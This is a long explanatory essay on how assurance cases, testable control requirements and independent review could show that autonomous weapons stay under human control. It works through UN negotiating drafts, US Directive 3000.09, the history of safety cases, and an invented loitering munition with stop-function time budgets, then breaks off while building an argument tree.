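# Assurance cases and independent review as evidence that autonomous weapons meet control requirements

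## Background: control requirements, certification and the missing regulator

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. British operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have to write one, and a regulator can keep the facility shut if the case is poor. An armed force could use the same method to argue that people control an autonomous weapon. Whether anyone should believe that argument depends a good deal on who reads it and what that reader can do if it is poor.

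An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), uses nearly the same definition. It covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can be autonomous even if a person sets the target parameters, as when a commander orders an attack on "radars of this type, in this valley" and software picks the particular radar. The group's chair told a later UN meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

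Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The committee also sees limits loosening on where forces use these weapons and what they target.

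### Three ways to control a weapon

People use "human control" to mean quite different arrangements. An example, invented along with its numbers, helps to keep them apart and is used from here on. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target. Before launch, a commander draws a fixed search area on a map and chooses which types of air-defence radar the munition may attack. The munition then searches that area for up to 30 minutes. Its receiver picks up radar signals and its software compares them with a stored list. If a signal matches, the munition dives at the source without further approval. An operator follows the flight over a radio link and can send a command to stop the attack. After the 30 minutes, the munition may no longer attack, even if it has found a radar.

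The commander's control lies in limits set before launch. The GGE on LAWS draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It adds that the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. These limits have the practical advantage of still working when the enemy jams the radio. But they depend on what the commander knew at launch, so they don't account for later changes, such as an ambulance column stopping beside a radar being targeted.

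Supervision during the attack is meant to cover that gap. The operator watches events and judges whether this is still the attack that the commander authorised. This requires a working link, a display that shows the right information, and enough attention to spare. Supervision can change the outcome only if the operator can also send commands.

Another control requirement is a stop function, which includes everything, human and technical, that must work for an operator to halt an attack in time. The stop button is only a small part of it. The operator has to notice a reason to stop, such as the presence of ambulances, then decide and act. The radio has to transmit the command, the software has to execute it, and the munition has to still be high enough to turn away.

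A state could claim "human control" with only some of this in place. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a 30-minute timer and no stop command would satisfy that line, although a timer is another limit set before launch. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye understands the final report's references to control as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That position is reasonable for some weapons, and limits alone might be enough over an empty stretch of sea. But it means that "people control this weapon" is too vague a claim to check.

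A control requirement states what people must be able to know, decide, limit or stop when they use the weapon. "The operator can halt any dive on a target until the last few seconds" is the beginning of one, but it also needs an operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets, weather and enemy actions for which the assurance case is claimed to hold.

This example is comparatively easy because the targets are radars. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) classes military radars, along with tanks and warships, as military objectives "by nature". Such an object is much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike than a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and commuters in the afternoon. The ICRC wanted states to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets and objected that the group's July 2026 draft had dropped the restriction.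 But airports and weather services also run radars, and people live and work near military ones. If an assurance case for the invented munition is hard to make, one for a weapon that attacks vehicles in a town will be harder.

### How an airliner gets its approval

Civil aviation has a settled way of deciding whether a complicated machine may operate, based on three concepts that people outside engineering often confuse. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide for non-specialists from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, explains two of them. Engineers verify a product by checking it against its specification ("did we build the thing right?") and validate it by checking it against what the user needs ("did we build the right thing?").

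Suppose an airliner's specification allows the spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift after touchdown, to open only when both main wheels bear weight. Tests show that the software does this, so it passes verification. Then a crew lands one wheel first in a crosswind on a wet runway, and the spoilers stay shut for the seconds when the crew most needs them. The fault is in the specification, which the software followed. The invented munition could fail in the same way. Its stop command might reach it within two seconds, as specified, but the operator's display might not show the chosen target until one second before impact, which could be too late to stop it.

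*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, which are rules laid down by an acknowledged authority. The paper describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, usually involving external review by a regulator. Unlike regulations, standards are documents that give guidance on how to prove compliance, and are mostly written by panels of experts.

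The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airliners in the United States. When a manufacturer applies for approval of a new type, the two sides first settle which rules apply, along with any special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance, does the analysis and testing at its own expense, and presents the evidence. The FAA can accept the evidence, ask for more, or refuse the certificate, without which the manufacturer cannot sell the airliner.

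The central rule for aircraft systems takes up less than a page and does not mention software. Roughly, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it has to be. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely, according to the FAA's guidance, that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type, and no single fault may be able to cause it. DO-178C, an industry guideline written by a committee of volunteers from across aviation, covers how to show this for software. The FAA recognises it as one acceptable means of doing so. For the more critical software, people outside the development team have to carry out some of the checks.

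A tester who did not write the code is independent in a limited sense. The tester will catch errors that the code's author misses, but both may well work for the same company and want the same delivery date. Independent review, in the sense that matters for weapons, means examination by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who want it approved. A regulator also has the legal power to refuse or withdraw approval. An airliner gets all three kinds of scrutiny, but a weapon may get only the separate tester.

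### From reactor licences to defence standards

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which used them for plant design after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every nuclear plant to have a licence before it could operate, and a standard licence condition is that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, traces the wider idea to an inquiry led by Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Robens held that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals rather than prescribe solutions.

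For a long time, nuclear safety cases were narratives that described the plant and explained why it was designed that way. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design in which computers handled more functions, including emergency shutdown, and they had no good way to cover software in a narrative. They began to require an explicit argument that connected each piece of evidence to the goal it supported. Bloomfield and Bishop credit the nuclear industry with a major influence on how engineers in general develop and assure safety-related computer systems.

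The offshore oil industry had not been required to produce safety cases when, on 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to the deaths of 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore safety division that had to turn this into law, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government examine their controls closely. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 percent within a decade, but nobody can separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the other changes the industry made after the disaster.

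British defence took up safety cases at about the same time, for its own reasons. Work on Interim Defence Standard 00-56, the defence ministry's standard on safety management, began early in 1989, well before Cullen reported. According to Geary, in *Safety Management*, its drafters started from the existing procedures of a large defence contractor. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a working group of the SCSC, Britain's professional network for safety-critical systems, lists the many safety-case rules and guidance documents that British defence now has for aircraft, land vehicles, explosives and other things. The working group also says that the method suits any property, though safety is the usual one, so in principle an assurance case could be made about control.

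Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that standards essentially specify the evidence to produce, while an assurance case adds an explicit argument for why that evidence is enough. Two old factory rules that Wilkinson cites illustrate the difference. Regulations of 1965 prohibited the use of a power press after anyone had set its tools, unless an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector could easily check whether this had been done. The Factories Act of 1961 had a broader rule: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced." The factory owner had to work out which parts were dangerous and what counted as secure, and be ready to defend the answer.

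A safety case extends the second approach to a whole installation, and the thinking that goes into preparing one is often more useful than the document itself. Wilkinson describes the operator of a 1970s platform who, while preparing a case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves. Fixing this cost some £6 million. A list of tests written before the platform's later modifications might never have revealed the problem. Autonomous weapons are in a similar position, since nobody yet has a trusted list of tests for human control over them.

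Checklists still have an advantage. Many experts argue over a published standard for years before anybody applies it, while perhaps a dozen people will ever closely read an assurance case written for a single system. The people who write the case naturally look for evidence that they are right, so the method depends heavily on a reader who looks for counterevidence.

### The state as customer, approver and user

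In civil schemes, operators write safety cases for a regulator. Wilkinson considers it essential to every British safety-case regime that the operator writes the case knowing that a competent and independent regulator will scrutinise it and may prohibit the activity. The regulator does not need to use this power often. It works mostly in advance, because an operator who expects close scrutiny does the analysis properly. Regulators also inspect installations, and Wilkinson reports that it was not unusual for them to find one that did not match its safety case. Sometimes the site was run better than the documents suggested, and sometimes it was run worse.

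The same state usually writes the requirement for a weapon, pays for its development, decides whether the result is good enough and uses it in war. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing note, on a UNODA meeting page, places three tasks within procurement: officials specify how people and machine will interact, conduct the legal review and carry out the assurance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to conduct the legal review, in which a state checks for itself whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, but those officials work for the department seeking the weapons.

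The state still has an interest in control. No commander wants a munition that dives at friendly radars or is wasted on a decoy. A military customer also knows far more than an outside inspector would about how its people will use a weapon. But it has a stronger interest in preventing a loss of control that would hurt the state's own forces than one that would endanger foreign civilians. British safety-case regimes involve workers in preparing a case, partly because the workers are the ones who suffer if it is wrong. People living near the hypothetical munition's search area will have no part in preparing its case. Unlike the FAA, the military approver is also harmed by delay in wartime.

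Some armed forces do have internal safety regulators. Britain's Defence Safety Authority publishes codes for munitions, explosives and land systems. According to the passage on land systems that SCSC reproduces, the purpose is to protect the ministry's employees, others whom its activities may affect, and the environment. "Others" could be read broadly, but the subject is accidents, such as a warhead going off in storage or a vehicle rolling over. Suppose instead that the munition locks on to a permitted radar, the operator sees the ambulances too late to send a stop command, and the warhead detonates as designed. Nothing has malfunctioned, so an inspector looking for accident risks could pass every component of that weapon without asking whether the operator had time to stop it.

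There is also no international body to assess an assurance case. The ICRC singles out several provisions of the July 2026 draft report as essential, including adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon selects and engages targets, and testing in realistic and variable environments. An assurance case would have to cover a lot to show that a weapon met these provisions, but no outside body would check it. Under the December 2025 version, states should conduct their own legal reviews and tests, may exchange review practices voluntarily, and must have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)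 reports that the November conference in Geneva, where any single country could block a decision, ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Even a treaty that adopted the December text unchanged would leave each state to review and test its own weapons and investigate its own incidents.

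## Writing control requirements that can be checked

An engineer writing a control requirement for a weapon will probably begin with an official text. In the United States, that text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive's policy section does not define "appropriate", so no weapon could fail a check based on that phrase alone.

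The conditions under it are more useful. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The weapon must also work against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing clearly which actions they perform and which the system performs. They also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

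Some of the requirements for the invented loitering munition are easy to check. A tester can check the boundary of its search area by flying the munition up to it, and the 30-minute timer by letting it run out. The interface is harder to judge. The munition could have a large, well-labelled stop button with a one-page procedure and still show the operator its target too late. The stated purpose of the directive's interface rules is "informed and appropriate decisions" by operators, so a strict reviewer could infer that operators need enough time to decide. A lenient reviewer could approve the weapon because the directive sets no numerical limit that it fails to meet.

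Under the Pentagon's directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of these weapons that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the under secretary and the department's chief AI officer must write testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles. One of those principles requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but it does not specify how quickly.

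### What happened to the UN wording

The equivalent UN wording changed several times in 2026. UNODA lists a rolling text of 5 June, drafts of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, required "human judgement and control". By 4 September, when Türkiye's delegate commented on the near-final text, the phrase had become "control and human judgment", according to a UN transcript.

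Delegates disagreed about that change of word order. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep "human" in front of both nouns because "control" on its own might include control by a machine, according to the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). A UN transcript shows that Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

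In September 2025, Pakistan proposed a helpful distinction between human judgement and human control. Under its proposal, human judgement covers whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on those judgements by starting an attack, stopping one, or changing its method or target. A requirement has to cover both, because a person can have one without the other. For example, an operator with a working stop button but a blank screen has no basis for deciding whether to press it. If the video is clear but the radio link is dead, the operator can see ambulances arriving at the target but can't stop the attack.

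The UN text lost some of its more checkable conditions in its last months. The June version limited how many engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously, but 한겨레21 reports that the final version does not. The magazine also reports the deletion of a clause that prohibited a weapon from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a person made or approved the change. Some weaker form of that clause may have survived, since Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting a paragraph 36(d) about mission parameters on the day of adoption.

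Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the drafters in January for removing the demand that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The words were back by June but were left out of the final report, after Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. On 3 September a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye then objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

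The last exchange was about the pass mark for "predictable", which can mean anything from "usually does what we expect" to "always does". A state that fears the stricter reading has good reason to want the word removed. At the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session on 3 September, the chair explained that elsewhere in the text "material" had replaced words such as "substantially", which were unhelpfully ambiguous. But testers cannot measure a "material" change either. The chair had also changed a duty to ensure understanding into a duty to ensure that people can understand, because the former is hard to do. Providing a good manual might satisfy the new duty even if no operator had read it.

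At the same session, the British delegate expected the text to prompt discussions among lawyers and engineers about what its principles mean, but those discussions will have to start without a treaty.

### One standard or several

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records two questions that the group's chair asked delegates while "context-appropriate" was still in the draft. The first was which contextual factors should decide how much control people need, and when. The second was whether people could sometimes exercise that control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The term was later deleted, but deleting it did not answer either question.

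Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give the main reason for letting the standard vary. A uniform rule would have to cover both a weapon that picks targets of opportunity where civilians are present and a defensive system that shoots down incoming rockets. They think milder forms of control might be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons confined to very limited surroundings. A warship's gun may have only a few seconds to hit an incoming missile, so a rule that gave a person time to consider every shot would in effect ban the gun. If the drafters weakened the rule enough to allow the gun, weapons used in a town could also fire after only a few seconds of human consideration. But Amoroso and Tamburrini call what they describe as the Dutch approach "deeply problematic" to the extent that it lets a weapon act without human restraint after deployment, especially where there are civilians.

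Supporters of a fixed standard worry about who gets to interpret the context. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon may not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. Article 36, an advocacy organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, wants states not to permit any weapon that lacks meaningful human control. It does not accept that nominal human input after activation makes a weapon less autonomous. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and cared less about which term the drafters used for that control.

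Governments are split in the same way. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. Austria's delegate warned against a "myriad of national approaches". Austria's argument is stronger where the same state buys, approves and uses the weapon. "Appropriate to the context" will tend to mean whatever the people who want the weapon think appropriate, and they will be under most pressure to relax the requirement in wartime. If the enemy jams the radio link, for example, they could argue that a stop command was never appropriate in that location.

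The warship's gun is still a problem for a single standard. Switzerland's delegate referred in September to a "two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others, and an assurance case can use a similar approach. The minimum requirements stay fixed, as do the questions that every requirement must address. SIPRI (2020), in a study with the ICRC, organised the problem around such questions, asking who uses the weapon, with what consequences, when people need to exercise control and how, including what type and degree of control they need in practice.

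The answers can then vary, provided that the armed force writes them down before it tests the weapon. To use invented distances, it might decide that limits set before launch are enough over open sea with no civilian vessel within 20 kilometres, but that an attack within 5 kilometres of a settlement also needs a working stop function. Because this is written down first, the force cannot decide after a failed test of the stop function that the settlement was too small to count.

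### From a phrase to a claim

Nobody could show that the sentence "The operator keeps appropriate control over the munition's attacks" is false. An assurance case needs claims, which are statements that can be true or false and need support. To turn the sentence into claims, its writer has to specify a person, a decision, the information needed for the decision, the time available, the operating envelope and a pass mark.

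Two people control the invented munition, and each needs a separate requirement because they know different things. The commander sets the limits before launch, perhaps with an hour to think and a legal adviser to consult. The operator monitors the munition after launch. The writer also has to specify what kind of operator the requirement assumes, since a stop function that works for the manufacturer's best test pilot might not work for a conscript in the sixth hour of a shift. In this example, the operator has passed the standard course.

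A control requirement must ask each person only for decisions they can make at that point. An operator can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage from scratch while a munition dives. But the operator may well be able to decide whether this is still the attack the commander authorised, given a short list of reasons to stop, such as a civilian or medical vehicle close to the target. Pakistan's questions about lawfulness and excessive harm are mostly for the commander, who has to answer them before launch.

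The design as described so far does not give the operator all the information they need. The munition has a receiver for finding radars but no camera, so its operator could see the type of radar and its position on a map, but not an ambulance beside it. The designers could add a camera, use images from another aircraft, or withdraw the claim that the operator can protect people who arrive after launch. Suppose they add the camera.

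The operating envelope then sets the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as daylight, weather that lets the camera see the ground, a working link and one munition per operator. It also has to define what counts as the system. The final UN report describes an autonomous weapon as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors and weapons this combination can change with the circumstances, so nobody may be able to say in advance exactly what it contains. For example, if the system was tested with a picture from a drone overhead, a reviewer could learn little from that test about how it would work with a picture from a slower source.

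The envelope should also cover targets. On 4 September the chair distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. For example, "the three radars of that battery" is a specific group, while "any radar of these types in the valley" is a category. More is required of the operator with a category, because people may not have looked at the site before launch.

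The requirements must also cover what the weapon does outside the envelope. Following the directive's rule that a weapon ends the engagement or seeks operator input, the designers could require that the munition never starts a dive without a working link and breaks off if it loses the link during one. The enemy could then easily protect the radar by jamming the link, so a commander might prefer to let the munition carry on and rely on the limits set before launch. That may be defensible over empty country, but the armed force then needs a different requirement for those attacks and can't claim that the operator could have stopped them.

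A pass mark has to count two kinds of mistake. If it covered only attacks that the operator should have stopped and didn't, an operator who stopped every attack would score perfectly. With invented figures, the finished requirement might read:

> In daylight, with a working link and one munition each, operators who have passed the standard course stop at least 95 of every 100 attacks in which a civilian or medical vehicle is visible within 50 metres of the radar. They stop no more than 10 of every 100 attacks with no listed reason to stop.

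A trial could now prove this wrong. Choosing 95 was not an engineering decision, though. It means accepting that up to five of every 100 attacks will go ahead with a civilian or medical vehicle in view, and a person with the authority to accept this should have to sign for it. The directive leaves "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the Pentagon's researchers to establish, and its policy section sets none.

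The requirement also doesn't yet mention time, though whether the munition can meet it depends mostly on how many seconds the operator has.

### A budget of twelve seconds

Suppose that the munition reports a target at second 0 and starts its dive. At second 12 it passes the last point from which it can still turn away and miss. Everything the stop function has to do must fit between those two moments:

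- The report and picture travel to the operator and appear on the screen, which takes 2 seconds.
- The operator notices the report, looks at the picture, decides to stop the attack and presses the button, which takes 6.
- The command travels to the munition in 1.
- The munition's software accepts the command and the munition pulls out of its dive in 1.

The total is 10 seconds, so the margin is 12 − (2 + 6 + 1 + 1) = 2 seconds. Counting backwards from the deadline also gives a limit on decision time. The operator sees nothing before second 2 and has to press the button by second 10, so even a skilled operator has at most 8 seconds to decide.

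Two seconds is a small margin. If haze makes the picture hard to read and the operator needs 9 seconds, the munition breaks off a second too late. Wind, a steeper dive or a lower starting height could also shorten the 12 seconds, so the envelope has to include a limit for each. The writer also needs to say whether "6 seconds" is an average or a figure that operators rarely exceed, because if it is an average, many decisions could take longer than 8 seconds.

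The pass mark should apply to the whole chain, from target report to completed turn, with the limits for single steps used as design aids. Testing each step only against its own limit hides failures. If each of the four steps keeps to its limit in 95 of 100 attacks, and the steps fail independently, all four keep to their limits in only about 81 attacks, because 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. The spare 2 seconds will cover the delay in some of the other 19. However, the steps may not fail independently, since jamming would probably slow both the picture on its way down and the command on its way up.

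Designers who want a larger margin could have the munition start its dive from higher up, which gives everyone more time. A worse way is to put a green or red light on the screen to show the operator what the software recommends. This might cut 6 seconds to 2, which would look like an improvement if judged by the time budget alone, but the operator would then mostly be agreeing with the software. The December 2025 UN draft asked states to guard against this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which it called "automation bias".

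### One operator, three munitions

Now the same operator watches three munitions, called A, B and C here, and all three report targets at second 0. The reports appear together after 2 seconds, but one person can examine only one picture at a time. If the operator finds a reason to stop each attack, the times in seconds are:

| Munition | Operator starts judging | Operator sends command | Munition has turned away | Against the 12-second limit |
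|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 to spare |
| B | 8 | 14 | 16 | 4 too late |
| C | 14 | 20 | 22 | 10 too late |

The operator can save the people near A, but first looks at C at second 14, when it is too late for anyone to stop it. Each munition on its own still passes the test from the previous example, and a requirement that "a human operator supervises every munition" would allow this arrangement. The table also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the operator switches between pictures instantly and judges the third as quickly as the first.

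The time between reports matters more than the number of munitions. If B reports 4 seconds after A, its deadline moves from second 12 to second 16. The operator finishes with A at second 8 and judges B until second 14, and B turns away at second 16, just in time. That leaves no margin, so C must report at least 6 seconds after B.

If each of the three munitions sent one report at a random moment in its 30 minutes, two reports would fall within 4 seconds of each other in about 1.3 percent of missions. But radar crews don't switch on at random. An air-defence unit that notices an attack may switch on several radars together, and an enemy who has worked out the operator's limits could do the same deliberately. The directive's condition about adaptive adversaries therefore rules out relying on the 1.3 percent figure.

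Several changes would help. The munitions could circle for another 10 seconds between reporting a target and diving, which raises the 12 seconds to 22, just enough for all three attacks. During the extra wait, however, a radar might switch off or its crew might shoot the munition down. The software could instead allow only one dive at a time. Or a single command could halt all three munitions, so that an operator who saw an ambulance beside A's target would have all of them turning away by second 10. That command would also stop two possibly sound attacks. Under the pass mark above, these would count as wrongful stops, so an operator keen to score well might hesitate to press the button. The simplest answer is to keep "one munition per operator" in the envelope and pay for the extra operators, although a commander who is short of people will want to change that limit.

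### What the numbers leave out

One could object on legal or ethical grounds that these requirements measure the wrong thing. The law prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and timing an operator can't show whether the harm would be excessive. An operator who stared at the screen for 6 seconds and let every attack proceed would meet the time budget while providing only the nominal input that Article 36 warns about. Measured targets also draw effort away from whatever nobody measures, as the red and green light shows. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful responsibility and accountability are only possible with meaningful human control. If an ambulance crew dies, proof that the operator's console met its display time will hardly convince their families that someone has taken responsibility.

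A numerical requirement can also go beyond what the law requires. Israel's delegation argued in September against making foreseeable effects a condition of lawful use. In its view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and surprises are common in battle. A commander could make that effort and still fall short of the 95-in-100 requirement. A munition could also pass every test and still be used in an unlawful attack because the commander chose the wrong valley.

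Much of this is right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a good result. The numbers are still useful because a bad result is much easier to interpret. An operator who had 1 second, or no picture, did not exercise judgement over that attack, whatever is written in the policy document. We can conclude that the operator had no control over C's target without a theory of moral responsibility. Without the time budget, the armed force could in good faith have kept describing C as a supervised weapon.

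Control requirements are often dropped if they lack even an imperfect measure. In Geneva, Italy was among the supporters of "traceable" and "explainable", arguing that they were important safeguards against unintended engagements. Both terms were dropped after other states complained that nobody could tell what they meant. Definitions might not have kept them in, since some of the objectors may have disliked the substance. But a term that no one can test is easy to delete, and if it stays, a state can easily claim to have satisfied it.

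Better measures also restore some of the lost content. A test of reaction time shows only that a person can press a button. The requirement above covers which attacks operators stop, so an operator who approves every attack will fail it, and so will one who stops every attack. The requirement still depends on a list of reasons for stopping. If the list includes ambulances but omits a family sheltering in the next building, operators may pass while doing the wrong thing. Deciding what belongs on the list is a legal and moral task, and the people who do it should sign the list.

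Some requirements, such as those for the commander's judgement before launch, have no sensible number, and the writer should not invent one. A requirement can still make the commander do two things before launch: look at a picture of the search area less than two hours old, and record how many civilians are likely to be there and why the attack is worth the risk to them. An inspector can check the age of the picture and the time of the entry. Another commander or a lawyer has to judge whether the reasons are good, and can do so only if the requirement made the commander write them down.

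## Building the argument from claims to evidence

Once an armed force has a testable control requirement, its engineers have to explain why their evidence shows that the weapon meets it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such explanation, the safety case for an air traffic control system, may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer might have to read several of those documents to learn why the operator's screen can be trusted. Authors therefore often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

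### Two ways to draw an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is the most widely used way to draw these trees. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines GSN's six main elements. The examples here come from the invented loitering munition.

| Element and shape | What the author writes in it | Example |
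|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim, as a full sentence | "A stop command reaches the munition within 1 second" |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the goals below support the goal above | "Argue over each step from button to turn" |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | "Radio trial report" |
| Context (rounded box) | A definition or a limit on the claim | "One munition per operator" |
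| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement that the author does not support | "Production radios match the trial radios" |
| Justification (oval marked J) | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | "These are the steps in the time budget" |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads connect a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that the author has not yet developed.

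Some of the rules matter more than the shapes. A solution only refers to evidence, so "Successful radio trial" doesn't belong in a circle. The trial's success is a claim, and it needs its own rectangle, where a reviewer can question it. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath them, so changing "one munition per operator" to "three" at the top of the tree changes the meaning of every claim below it, even if their wording stays the same.

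Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) does the same job with three elements. Claims are assertions about the system, evidence is factual material, and arguments explain how the evidence or the smaller claims justify the larger one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, build their trees from five standard kinds of step, which came from an analysis of real safety cases:

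- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. The stop function works if each of its steps works.
- Concretion makes a claim more precise. "In time" becomes "before second 12".
- Substitution replaces one object with an equivalent one. A trial munition with an inert warhead stands in for an armed one.
- Calculation works out a value. The steps take 2 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 10 seconds, which is less than 12.
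- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a document, such as the radio trial report.

The choice of notation depends mostly on taste and available software. The British Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes GSN and claim trees, which resemble CAE, as similar techniques. Neither makes an argument true, as the GSN standard warns, and a bad argument can still be laid out in a tidy diagram.

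### The reason behind each step

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work heavily influenced the early development of GSN, held that an argument needs a claim, evidence, and a reason why the evidence supports the claim, which he called a warrant. Suppose that all 400 stop commands in a trial reached the munition within a second, and an engineer concludes that commands will arrive as quickly in an attack. The warrant is that radio conditions in the trial were at least as difficult as any in the operating envelope. The engineer may think this too obvious to write down, but if the trial took place over flat ground and the radars are in a valley, the warrant is wrong.

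In GSN, an author can state the reason for a step in a strategy or a justification, but can also draw an arrow without giving one. The five CAE steps are stricter because each has a side claim, which justifies the step and needs its own support. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but add that a real case would have to spell them out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that every inference should be deductive if possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. In most current assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Dividing the stop function into steps is deductive only if the list of steps is complete, so the author has to claim that it is complete and support that claim. An author who can't yet do this can add a side claim, "something missing here", and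 leave it without evidence to remind readers of the tree about the gap.

They also want evidence that could tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they discuss compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

In the radio trial, to use made-up probabilities, a good link would pass over flat ground 95 percent of the time. A link that fails behind ridges would pass 90 percent of the time, because flat ground has no ridges. The score is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, so the 400 successes are almost no evidence about how the link performs in valleys. Over hills, the bad link might pass only 5 percent of the time, and the score rises to 0.90 / 1.00 = 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases. Asking whether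 a bad system would also have passed, and answering "probably" or "hardly ever", gives most of the benefit.

Real engineering arguments are rarely deductive, so the author moves all the doubt into a broad side claim such as "trial conditions were representative". This is a valid objection to the method, but the side claim does show the reviewer where to look for the doubt. There is less evidence that the method, Assurance 2.0, produces better decisions. Its developers report "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers. In a study of 19 practitioners cited by *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

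### A fragment for the munition

The top claim for the munition might read, "Within the operating envelope, the operator can prevent any attack they judge wrong." But this claim would be true even if the operator's screen were blank, because the operator would then judge no attack wrong. The argument therefore needs separate branches for judgement and control, a distinction Pakistan draws.

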